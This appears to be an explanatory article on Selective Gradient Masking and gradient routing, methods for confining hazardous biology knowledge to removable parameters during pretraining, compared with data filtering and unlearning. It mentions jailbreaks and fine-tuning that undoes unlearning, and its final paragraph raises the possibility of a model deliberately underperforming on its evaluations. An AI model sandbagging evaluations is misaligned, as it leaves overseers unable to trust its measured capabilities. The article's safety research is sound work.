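# Selective Gradient Masking: confining dangerous knowledge to removable parameters during pretraining

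## Why remove knowledge during pretraining, and what gradient routing offered

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) trains a language model so that what it learns about one chosen subject collects in a small reserved set of parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Igor Shilov, then a fellow at the AI company Anthropic, and seven co-authors proposed it in *Beyond Data Filtering* (December 2025). It refines gradient routing, a more general technique that Alex Cloud, one of the co-authors, had published with four others in 2024.

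### Pretraining and dual-use knowledge

A language model is a function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside that function. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model works through a huge body of text and a program scores its predictions. The score is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

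$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in a text of $T$ tokens, and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. The loss is low when the model gives the correct tokens high probabilities. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss through each layer of the network to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. An optimiser moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch of text.

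Standard pretraining doesn't control where a model stores a piece of knowledge. Pages on influenza and pastry update the same parameters, so there is no separate set of virology parameters to remove afterward.

That matters because some of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the usual examples. Virology can help a researcher make a vaccine or help someone else design a pathogen, and the skills used to patch a security hole can also be used to exploit it. Developers worry most about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

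### The existing defences

Developers add most safeguards after pretraining. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and use separate models, called classifiers, to screen its inputs and outputs. The dangerous knowledge stays in the model, so a user can still extract it with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past both safeguards. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers and train it to stop refusing.

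Unlearning goes further and alters the trained model so that it no longer shows the knowledge. One common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) until its internal activity on the unwanted subject turns to noise. Such changes tend to be shallow. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attacker who fine-tunes the model again can consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps, often fewer. The attacker may not need dangerous text. Circuit breaking, another method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful material, rapidly lost its effect when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

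Data filtering avoids this problem by leaving dangerous documents out of the training data, so there is no hidden knowledge to recover. In the most thorough public test of this approach, O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful to a bioweapons effort. On the questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered ones about 34%, where chance is 25%. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. They could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, which no method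 that only removes stored knowledge would prevent.

Filtering is already in commercial use. OpenAI's documentation for an open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), describes filtering the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

The weak point of data filtering is the labels. A person, or more likely a program that takes little compute, has to decide which of several hundred million documents belong to the subject being removed. O'Brien and colleagues started with a list of 6,178 technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. On a test set that included real web pages, this list had a recall of 98% (the share of target documents it caught) and a precision of 44% (the share of flagged documents that were on target). Deleting everything it flagged removed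 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The 44% is the keyword list's precision, although Shilov and colleagues cite it as the score of a hazardous-biology classifier. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a neural classifier to recheck flagged documents, which reduced the share removed in the final phase of pretraining from 9.36% to 4.96%.

The over-deletion apparently mattered little in these experiments, since O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline on benchmarks outside biology. The 2% of target documents that the filter misses are probably a more serious problem, because the model learns from them as it would from any other document. Shilov and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse with scale, since larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

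Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar study at Anthropic that targeted CBRN material. Their filter lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on harmless tests. Guessing would give 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing.

The same study shows how hard it is to judge the quality of the labels. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, had the highest F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) at 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second check after the small model. On real pretraining data, the two together did worse than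 the small model alone, and accuracy on harmful questions was slightly higher than with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. They left open whether fine-tuning would bring the filtered knowledge back.

A filtered training run also produces only one model with one fixed set of capabilities, which is why Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument". A developer who wants to offer virology knowledge to a vetted biosecurity laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to pay for two pretraining runs.

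### Gradient routing

In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead let the model train on everything and controlled which part of the network learned from which text. If the dangerous material changes only a known part of the network, the developer can delete that part afterwards.

The control sits in the backward pass, the stage at which backpropagation computes the gradient. Think of the network as a graph whose nodes are intermediate results, each feeding the nodes after it. Ordinary backpropagation gets the gradient at a node $v$ by adding up the contributions from every node $u$ that $v$ feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the example $z$:

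$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u \in \mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha_{(v,u)}(z)\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

The tilde marks the altered derivative. When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is normal training. An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, so the model learns nothing from the example through it. The set of weights for an example is its mask, and in practice Cloud and colleagues needed only a few masks, applied at a few layers. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, is unchanged, so the whole network is still used to predict every token.

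For removing knowledge they divided the data into a forget set, on the subject to be removed, and a retain set, on everything the model should keep. They then followed a procedure they named Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Expand: add new neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train from scratch on all the data. On tokens typical of the forget set, reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, if necessary below zero, so that the new neurons do the learning. Retain data updates everything as usual.
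3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on retain data to repair the damage.

The most careful test in the gradient routing paper used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 simple children's stories. Stories that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland went into the forget set, which was about 20% of the data. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of five layers and routed gradients token by token, with the strongest mask on "tree", a weaker one on "bird" and none on "the". To imitate imperfect labelling, they then hid the labels of a varying share of the forget stories and treated them as retain data.

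When every forget story was labeled, filtering was the most robust method, as expected, because the filtered model had never trained on a forest story. When any labels were missing, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more than filtering did, and the advantage remained after retraining on 64 forget stories. But it also raised the loss on the retain set, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed. The damage is visible in how one ablated model continued an opening about a kind girl named Lily, which had no trees in it, with "she saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

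### The absorption hypothesis

It may seem odd that routing could beat filtering with exactly the same labels. Cloud and colleagues explain it by what they call absorption, which has three steps:

1. Routing the labelled examples to a region creates features there that are useful for the wider subject.
2. Because the whole network takes part in every prediction, those features also help to predict unlabelled text on the subject, and so reduce the error on it.
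3. With the error already reduced, there is little pressure to learn the same features anywhere else.

If filtering misses a dangerous document, the model keeps whatever it learns from it. With gradient routing, if the hypothesis holds, much of that knowledge still goes into the parameters marked for deletion.

DEMix, one of the rival methods in the story experiment, gives this some support. It uses separate blocks of neurons for the forget and retain data and activates only one at a time, so step 2 cannot happen. An unlabelled forest story goes through the retain block, which has to learn about forests by itself. Deleting DEMix's forget block removed the knowledge only when every label was present. DEMix differs from gradient routing in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Shilov and colleagues later looked for absorption more directly by measuring which parameters unlabelled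 examples update.

A second experiment showed how far the effect can spread. In a model of 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single token, "California", to one entry of the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads from and writes to. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Sacramento and "Los", none of which they had routed. Changing that one number during text generation made the model write about California. This spread helps when labels are incomplete, but a developer who deleted the entry to remove knowledge of California would also lose some knowledge of related things, such as Oregon.

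In the largest test, which came closest to the intended use, Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text mixed with biology papers from the WMDP collection. They routed just 20 tokens, among them "virus", "DNA", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They next fine-tuned the model briefly on web text, and then on two virology samples for twenty steps. This left the loss 0.182 above its starting point on virology text and 0.032 above it on general text. The probability the model gave to the correct next token had therefore fallen by about 17% on virology text and about 3% on general text, as geometric averages. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the increase in virology loss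 only from 0.182 to 0.171, so the model had also become worse at predicting other words in virology text.

These numbers show that something specific to virology was removed. They are weaker evidence that the removal would last, because the repair on general text used about 4,000 passages while the relearning used only two, and an attacker would probably use more.

### What remained to fix

Some of the general damage may be unavoidable. Cloud and colleagues call capabilities entangled when they depend on shared computation, as the biology behind a vaccine and the biology behind a weapon do. They saw a version of this even with handwritten digits. They could train an image model to keep 0–4 and 5–9 in separate halves of its internal code, but only by adding a penalty that pushed the code towards fewer active entries. They therefore claim only that gradient routing plausibly reduces the damage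 from removing an entangled capability, and accept that some damage may always remain.

But the team attributed only part of the loss of general performance to entanglement. In a post about the paper, also titled *Gradient Routing*, they reported that the method needed careful tuning and that this loss "hints at a flaw in our application of the method". Shilov and colleagues trace the problem to the 2024 version's masking of the gradients of activations, the values that neurons pass on during a prediction. Blocking a gradient at a neuron also stops it from reaching earlier parts of the network through that neuron, so parameters that should have learned from the example normally receive a distorted signal. When Shilov and colleagues tried the 2024 version on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set, the model finished training with roughly the losses that a model trained on filtered data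 had reached a fifth of the way through.

The isolation was also incomplete, because forget data (the dangerous text) could still update weights that the developer meant to keep. The 2024 version masked only some layers, and forget data continued to update all the others. Even in masked layers, it could update the down-projection, the weights that carry each neuron's output onward. Their gradient depends on the neuron's activation and the error signal from later layers, and masking the activation's gradient changes neither.

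## How Selective Gradient Masking works

In SGTM, the developer reserves some of the model's parameters, sorts the training data into three sets, trains on each set by its own rule, and then sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method changes gradient routing in two ways. It masks the gradients from forget data at the parameters, in every layer, and it trains the model on some of the data with the reserved parameters switched off, so that the rest of the network can work without them.

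### Reserving the parameters

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part has several heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The other part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a set of units, or neurons, that processes each position in the text separately. Before training, the developer reserves a few heads and MLP units in every layer as forget parameters. The others are retain parameters.

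Shilov and colleagues first tried this on a model of 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. The model has 12 layers and represents each token as a list of 512 numbers. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which works with 512 / 32 = 16 numbers, and 64 of the 2,048 MLP units:

| Reserved in each layer | Size | Parameters |
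|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value weights of one head | 3 × 512 × 16 | 24,576 |
| Weights carrying that head's output onward | 16 × 512 | 8,192 |
| Weights into 64 MLP units | 512 × 64 | 32,768 |
| Biases of those units | 64 | 64 |
| Weights out of those units | 64 × 512 | 32,768 |
| Total | | 98,368 |

Reserving one head and 64 units per layer over 12 layers takes about 1.2 million parameters, or 1.8% of the model. In a larger model of 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia with biology as the forget set, reserving the same number per layer takes about 4.2 million parameters, or 1.7%.

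A few parameters belong to no head or unit. The largest group is the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. By default these count as retain parameters, so forget data cannot change them. In the Spanish experiment, however, both languages updated the embeddings, because Spanish stories contain many tokens that English ones never use. Spanish text therefore changed some parameters that stayed in the model after removal.

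### Sorting the data

SGTM doesn't need a firm label for every document. Documents that a classifier confidently places in the target subject form the labelled forget set, and those it confidently places outside the subject form the retain set. Documents whose classification is uncertain go into an unlabelled set, which may contain material from both inside and outside the subject.

The experiments used a simpler way of labelling documents. For Wikipedia, an existing topic classifier categorized every article. Shilov and colleagues put all the biology articles, 3.7% of the tokens, in the forget set. They put a random 10% of the other articles in the retain set and treated the remaining 90% as unlabelled. For the stories, the retain set was a random 25% of the English text. "Unlabelled" therefore describes how the training program treats a document, whose topic may be known.

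### The three training rules

Write $\theta_f$ for the forget parameters, $\theta_r$ for the retain parameters, $L(\theta_f,\theta_r)$ for the loss on the current example and $\eta$ for the size of a training step. With the simplest optimiser, the rules are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{forget:}\quad & \theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_f} L(\theta_f,\theta_r)\\
\text{retain:}\quad & \theta_r \leftarrow \theta_r - \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_r} L(0,\theta_r)\\
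\text{unlabelled:}\quad & (\theta_f,\theta_r) \leftarrow (\theta_f,\theta_r) - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_f,\theta_r)
\end{aligned}$$

A forget example runs through the whole model as usual, and backpropagation computes every gradient. The program then sets the retain parameters' gradients to zero before the optimiser updates the model, so only the forget parameters learn from the example. The retain parameters still contribute to the prediction, so the forget parameters can build on what the retain parameters already supply, such as general grammar, and don't have to learn it themselves. Shilov and colleagues compare this with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes a model and trains small modules added to it.

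For a retain example, the program temporarily sets the forget parameters to zero during the forward pass, so the rest of the network has to predict the text alone. This limits how much general performance falls when the forget parameters are finally removed, because the retain parameters could otherwise learn to depend on them. The 2024 version did not do this and needed fine-tuning after deletion to repair the model. Retain examples need no gradient mask, because a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero produces no output and receives no gradient.

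Unlabelled examples, which make up most of the data, update all the parameters with no intervention. This makes absorption possible, because a virology page that the classifier missed can still train the removable parameters. If the program switched those parameters off for unlabelled text, the page could train only the parameters that the developer means to keep.

A missed page in the retain set would teach the target subject to the parameters that are kept, so the retain set should contain only documents that are very unlikely to be on that subject. The tests with deliberately hidden labels did not cover this error, because Shilov and colleagues put the undiscovered Spanish stories into the unlabelled set and kept the retain set purely English. The Wikipedia experiment was more exposed to it, because the random tenth of non-biology articles in its retain set probably included some medical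 and environmental articles with biology in them.

When training ends, the developer permanently sets $\theta_f$ to zero. In most experiments, Shilov and colleagues then trained one extra number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary before measuring the loss. Each number raises or lowers its token's score by the same amount in every context. They did this because zeroing parameters can make some tokens so improbable that the loss becomes very large, even though a simple correction would recover much of the performance, and they did not want to count this as forgetting. They fitted the numbers on both forget and retain data, with 100 times as much weight on the retain loss, and did the same for the models trained on filtered data.

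### Why mask parameters and not activations

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how SGTM's masks differ from the activation masks of 2024. Let the retain unit be $h_r = u_r x$ and the forget unit $h_f = u_f x$, and let the output be

$$y = v_r h_r + v_f h_f$$

The $u$ weights lead into the units and the $v$ weights lead out of them. Take $x = 1$, $u_r = 1$, $u_f = 0.5$, $v_r = 0.6$ and $v_f = 0.2$. The output is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Suppose this is a forget example with a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. By the chain rule, the gradient for $v_r$ is the error times $h_r$, or −0.30, and the gradient for $u_r$ is the error times $v_r$ times $x$, or −0.18.

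| Gradient at | Ordinary training | Masking the activation $h_r$ | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |
| $u_r$ | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| $v_f$ | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| $u_f$ | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| $x$ (the signal to earlier layers) | −0.21 | −0.03 | −0.21 |

In the code that Cloud and colleagues published, a masked activation keeps its value but passes no gradient back. As a result, $u_r$, which comes before the mask, receives no gradient, but the down-projection $v_r$, which comes after it, still receives one. SGTM sets both gradients to zero.

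Suppose we take one training step of size 0.1 and then delete the forget unit. Before the step, the retain unit alone gave an output of 0.600. After an ordinary step it gives 0.641, closer to the target of 1, so some of what was learned from the forget example survives the deletion. With activation masking it gives 0.630, so nearly three quarters of the unwanted learning remains. With SGTM it still gives 0.600. The proportions depend on the numbers chosen here, but the leak through $v_r$ disappears only if $h_r$ or the error is zero.

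The bottom row of the table shows the other fault of activation masking. An earlier layer would normally receive a signal of −0.21 through $x$. The mask on $h_r$ removes the part that comes through the retain unit and leaves −0.03, a seventh of the correct value. In a real transformer, less of the signal is lost, because each layer adds its output to its input and some of the gradient bypasses the layer. But earlier layers still adjust as if the masked units had no effect on the prediction. SGTM computes all the gradients before discarding some, so the forget parameters in every layer learn from an accurate signal.

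Members of the gradient routing team had identified this change well before the SGTM paper. *Selective modularity: a research agenda*, which "Jacob and Alex" (apparently Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and Alex Cloud, co-authors of both papers) posted on the forum LessWrong in early 2025, reports that masking parameters makes it possible to route in more layers "while damaging performance less". It also proposes occasionally training the model with the removable part switched off, an idea that became SGTM's retain rule, and warns that this step could teach the remaining model harmful capabilities if the labels are imperfect.

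### Testing the variants

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with four related methods on the Wikipedia task, always reserving one attention head and 64 MLP units per layer. They plotted the loss on biology against the loss on other subjects throughout training. If two methods have the same loss on other subjects, the one with the higher biology loss has the better trade-off. The reference was a "weak filter", meaning ordinary training with only the biology articles left out.

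The 2024 version of gradient routing learned very slowly but had about the same trade-off as the weak filter. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving the mask, since the 2024 version also leaves some layers unmasked. Using the same settings for every method may also have put the 2024 version at a disadvantage, because it was known to need careful tuning.

Another variant switches the retain parameters off during the forward pass on forget examples, so the model has to predict biology text using only the small reserved part. Its trade-off was again similar to the weak filter's. The model also learned more slowly, though the slowdown was smaller than with the 2024 version.

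The other two variants are closer to SGTM. One lets forget data update all the output projections, the weights that carry the results of the heads and MLP units onward ($v_r$ in the example above). The other masks only the weights into the MLP units, and closely resembles Memorization Sinks, a 2025 method for isolating memorised text. Both variants ended with a lower loss on general subjects than SGTM, but their trade-offs were worse than those of SGTM and of simply filtering out the biology articles.

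The variant with unmasked output projections gives the cleanest evidence that the leak matters, because nothing else in the method changes. But the leak can't explain the whole ranking. The 2024 version leaves the same weights exposed and still stayed on the weak filter's curve, although it covered only the early, high-loss part. Strict isolation also reduces general performance, since each time Shilov and colleagues relaxed SGTM's masks, general performance improved and removal got worse.

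### What happens inside the model

If absorption works as the 2024 paper proposed, a trained SGTM model should direct new Spanish text towards its forget parameters even when nothing marks the text as Spanish. Shilov and colleagues tested this on a bilingual model that they had trained with perfect labels. They ran held-out English and Spanish stories through it with all masks off, and for each story computed the relative gradient norm:

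$$\frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

This is the overall size of the gradient for a group of parameters, divided by the overall size of those parameters. It estimates how strongly an example would change the parameters relative to their current size.

The gradients followed the pattern expected from absorption. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters, and English stories did the reverse. The forget parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

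The retain parameters' gradients were only slightly larger for English than for Spanish, although one might have expected Spanish to leave these parameters nearly untouched. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fit their other results, in which leaving up to a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled barely weakened the removal. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size. This is plausible, since gradients of equal size can change a model in very different ways, but they did not test it. The measure is also relative, and the retain parameters are over fifty times as numerous, so a small relative gradient there can still be a larger total change than a big relative gradient in the forget parameters. The test supports the idea that the forget parameters specialise, but it is poor evidence that the retain parameters stay free of Spanish.

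A later study, *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026), looked at a model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes for a text. The study used SGTM to vary how far a model separates biology from everything else. The team trained six models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps and ordinary training before that. They did not zero the reserved parameters afterwards.

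The researchers switched SGTM on late in training rather than applying it to random examples throughout, because they expected absorption to produce strong separation even if only a small share of examples were scattered this way. To measure the separation, they took 1,024 texts from each subject group, averaged the final-layer activations for each text, and compared the resulting sets of points using three statistical measures of distance. By all three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of SGTM steps grew, with most of the change between 40% and 60%.

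Wybitul and colleagues also compared two groups that SGTM had treated alike: articles on subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, and articles on everything else. These groups also moved apart, though three to four times less than biology and the general articles. They suspect that the reserved parameters absorbed unlabelled biology content from the medical and chemical articles. This fits the gradient test, but separation in the final layer does not show that the retain parameters are free of biology, because the reserved parameters were still active and their output alone could push biology texts away from the rest.

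The team then applied three unlearning methods to each model, without using information about how it had been trained, and compared the damage to general knowledge once the biology loss had risen by 0.4. With RMU, and with a method that directly raises the loss on biology text, the most separated models lost about four times less general performance than the model trained without SGTM. With a third method, which pushes the parameters away from their original values while training on general text, they lost about 1.3 times less, and the error ranges overlapped. RMU did very little general damage to any of the models, so the fourfold difference is small in absolute terms. Under RMU, the model with 20% SGTM steps also did about as well as the most separated models, despite being less separated.

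On the subjects close to biology, the method that raises the biology loss did about a quarter as much damage to the separated models, as before, but the models showed no clear order under RMU. Wybitul and colleagues repeated each unlearning run with five random seeds but trained only one model for each share of SGTM steps, so the jump between 40% and 60% may be partly due to chance differences between training runs. They also point out that SGTM may change other properties of a model besides the separation, so the experiment can't attribute the whole reduction in damage to the separation.

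## Comparison with data filtering when labels are wrong

Data filtering is hard to improve on when the classifier is perfect, but Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM for the more likely case in which the classifier misses some of the target material. They first compared the two methods on a bilingual corpus, where they knew the language of every story and could add labelling errors deliberately. They then compared them on Wikipedia, where the errors came from an existing topic classifier.

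### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The bilingual corpus combines TinyStories, a public collection of simple children's stories in English, with a Spanish translation by Claude 3 Haiku. The English half has 466 million tokens and the Spanish half 718 million, because the tokenizer was trained mainly on English and splits Spanish words into more tokens. Shilov and colleagues trained 64-million-parameter models on this corpus and hid the label on a growing share of the Spanish stories. In the SGTM runs these stories went into the unlabelled set, and in the filtered runs they stayed in the training data.

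Filtering lost much of its effect as soon as a few Spanish stories got through. SGTM's Spanish loss fell more slowly as the share of missed stories rose, and it was higher than filtering's at every non-zero rate. With 1% missed, or about 7 million tokens, SGTM finished with almost the same Spanish loss as a model trained on no Spanish. It did slightly worse than filtering on English, with a final loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

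Real classifiers also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless documents. In a second set of runs, Shilov and colleagues varied recall (the share of Spanish stories labelled as Spanish) and the false positive rate (the share of English stories labelled as Spanish). Filtering discards the mislabelled English stories. SGTM uses them to update only the forget parameters, so the model loses most of what it learned from them when the developer sets those parameters to zero.

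With perfect recall, filtering removed Spanish at least as well as SGTM. At lower recall, SGTM removed more at most combinations of error rates, and its lead was largest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering gave lower English loss at most combinations of error rates. That gap was widest when the classifier was good, which is when SGTM is least needed, and it narrowed as the classifier got worse.

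The English comparison slightly favors SGTM. Each model in the sweep made one pass through its own data, so with perfect labels the filtered model trained on 466 million tokens and the SGTM model on about 1.2 billion. SGTM used roughly two and a half times the compute and still did worse on English. The difference in compute would matter much less in practice, since dangerous text makes up a tiny part of a real corpus, whereas Spanish made up 61% of this one.

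Comparing the methods at the same error rates may also be slightly unfair to filtering. A developer can make any classifier stricter, which raises both its recall and its false positive rate, and one who relied on filtering alone would have good reason to do so.

### Leakage

Shilov and colleagues wanted to know how much the kept parameters learn from the Spanish that the classifier misses. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, which gave them a curve from the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. For any SGTM model, they could then read off how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. Leakage is that number as a share of the unlabelled Spanish:

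$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs for the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the parameters meant to hold Spanish were removed, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore 0.965 / 144, or about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. A filter would have had to find about 99.9% of the Spanish to match what SGTM achieved with a classifier that found 80%.

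For the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Models of 34, 18 and 8 million parameters leaked progressively more. The larger models also trained on more data, so the trend isn't due to size alone. Still, it is encouraging that leakage fell even though Shilov and colleagues reserved 64 MLP units per layer at every size, which is an eighth of the units in the smallest model and a thirty-second in the largest. It is unknown whether leakage would keep falling in models up to a thousand times larger.

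The absolute numbers call for some caution because this measurement omits the correction usually applied after zeroing the parameters. Some of the high Spanish loss may come from tokens that the zeroing made extremely improbable, in which case the true leakage is higher.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

For the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained the 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens and added no labelling errors. Each article was labelled only with the topic the classifier scored highest, so an article about a disease could be labelled as medicine and still contain a good deal of biology.

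The paper compares SGTM with two data filters. The weak filter removes only the biology articles. The strict filter also removes articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the other categories most likely to contain biology. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the results are averages over three runs.

Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because lowering the loss from 3 to 2 takes far more compute than lowering it from 10 to 9. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted each loss into a compute penalty. They trained ordinary models of four sizes, from 34 to 254 million parameters, and fitted a curve $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$ relating the loss $L$ to the training compute $C$. If the full-sized ordinary model has a loss of $L_0$ and lies on the curve, then a model with loss $L$ has a penalty of

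$$1 - \left(\frac{L_0}{L}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A penalty of 95% on biology means that an ordinary model would predict biology text equally well after 5% of the training compute. The penalties were:

| Test articles | SGTM | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (to be removed) | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

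The negative figures mean that the filtered models did better on general knowledge than the ordinary model, which would have needed 10% or 15% more compute to match them. The filtered models trained for the same number of steps but without biology, so more of their training was on history, geography and culture. The 5% figure therefore understates SGTM's penalty for a developer who would otherwise filter. Measured against the weak filter, SGTM's general performance corresponds to about 14% less compute (0.95 / 1.10). Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's general penalty as 5% in most places and 6% at the end of the same appendix, but the difference is too small to matter.

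SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and kept much more of the neighbouring sciences, where its performance corresponds to 62% of the ordinary model's compute, compared with 33% for the strict filter. The choice between SGTM and the weak filter is less clear. SGTM left compute-equivalent biology knowledge of 1%, compared with 5% for the weak filter, but its compute penalty on the neighbouring sciences was 38% instead of 7%. The 1% figure is also uncertain because it comes from extending the fitted curve below its smallest model, which used about 1.8% of the largest one's compute.

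Shilov and colleagues concede that the 95% penalty might make filtering look practical, but they argue that larger models need fewer examples. That prediction may well be true, though this experiment did not show it.

The team repeated the biology experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the forget set and history, biography and transportation as the related subjects, and the pattern was nearly the same. SGTM had the better trade-off but again finished with a higher loss on the retained subjects.

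### How much the comparisons establish

Shilov and colleagues base their main claim on comparisons at equal retain loss throughout training, in which SGTM's biology loss was always higher than either filter's. Matching retain loss is sensible because it rules out the possibility that SGTM's biology loss was higher only because the model was worse at everything.

But the comparison leaves out the extra compute SGTM needs. The filtered model that matches SGTM's retain loss has not finished training, and a developer would go on training it. An unfinished run is also worse than a shorter run planned to end at that point, because its learning rate has not yet come down, and the last part of that decay usually lowers the loss a good deal. A filtered model could therefore probably match SGTM's English loss with less than 80% of the compute.

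A bigger gap is that the bilingual experiment tested only random labelling errors. The unlabelled Spanish stories were a random sample, so similar stories had labels. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document. A keyword list like the one O'Brien and colleagues used, for example, will miss every document that avoids its terms, however dangerous. Absorption depends on the forget parameters first learning features from labelled examples that also help with unlabelled ones. If a whole type of document is never labelled, the forget parameters may have few useful features for it, leaving the kept parameters to learn it.

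Nobody seems to have properly tested how SGTM compares with filtering when label errors depend on the content. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that a successor to SGTM also beat filtering with half the labels missing. But they too removed the labels without regard to content, and they list errors that "aren't random and independent from the data" as an open question.

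The Wikipedia experiment comes closer, since biology in a medical article differs systematically from biology in a biology article. The results on neighbouring sciences suggest that SGTM can handle this difference. It learned more from those articles than the strict filter allowed, yet ended with less biology knowledge than the weak filter, which trained on the same articles. But the biology test articles were ones that the same classifier had labelled as biology, so they are of the type that SGTM had labels for. Knowledge of the biology that the classifier tends to label as medicine could have remained in the model without affecting the measured biology loss.

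Finally, all of these results are measured in loss. The models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, so it is unclear what a 99% penalty would mean for someone trying to get help with a pathogen. A few tokens with very high losses could also raise the average while the model predicted the rest as well as before. To check for this, Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss of every token in the biology test set. They found moderately higher losses across many tokens and no long tail of extreme losses, as one would expect if the model had lost broad knowledge of the subject.

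### The debate on LessWrong

Some of these points predate the first published results for SGTM. Nardo (2025) made three arguments in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a LessWrong post from 2 September 2025 that used the 2024 experiments as evidence.

Nardo said that absorption makes routing more tolerant of mislabelled text than filtering is, provided the designated part of the model is large enough to hold the knowledge. As evidence, Nardo pointed to the story experiment. With half the labels present, deleting the added neurons raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, while filtering raised it by about 0.3.

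The second argument, about access, is that filtering needs a separate training run for each combination of dangerous knowledge that a developer might want to offer. With $N$ categories there are $2^N$ combinations, so four categories take 16 runs. A developer could in principle cover them all with one routed model by deleting different parts of it. Nardo's last argument was that a developer could gradually switch off a designated part and watch how the model's behaviour changes. For instance, removing what a model knows about its evaluations might reveal that it had been deliberately underperforming on them.

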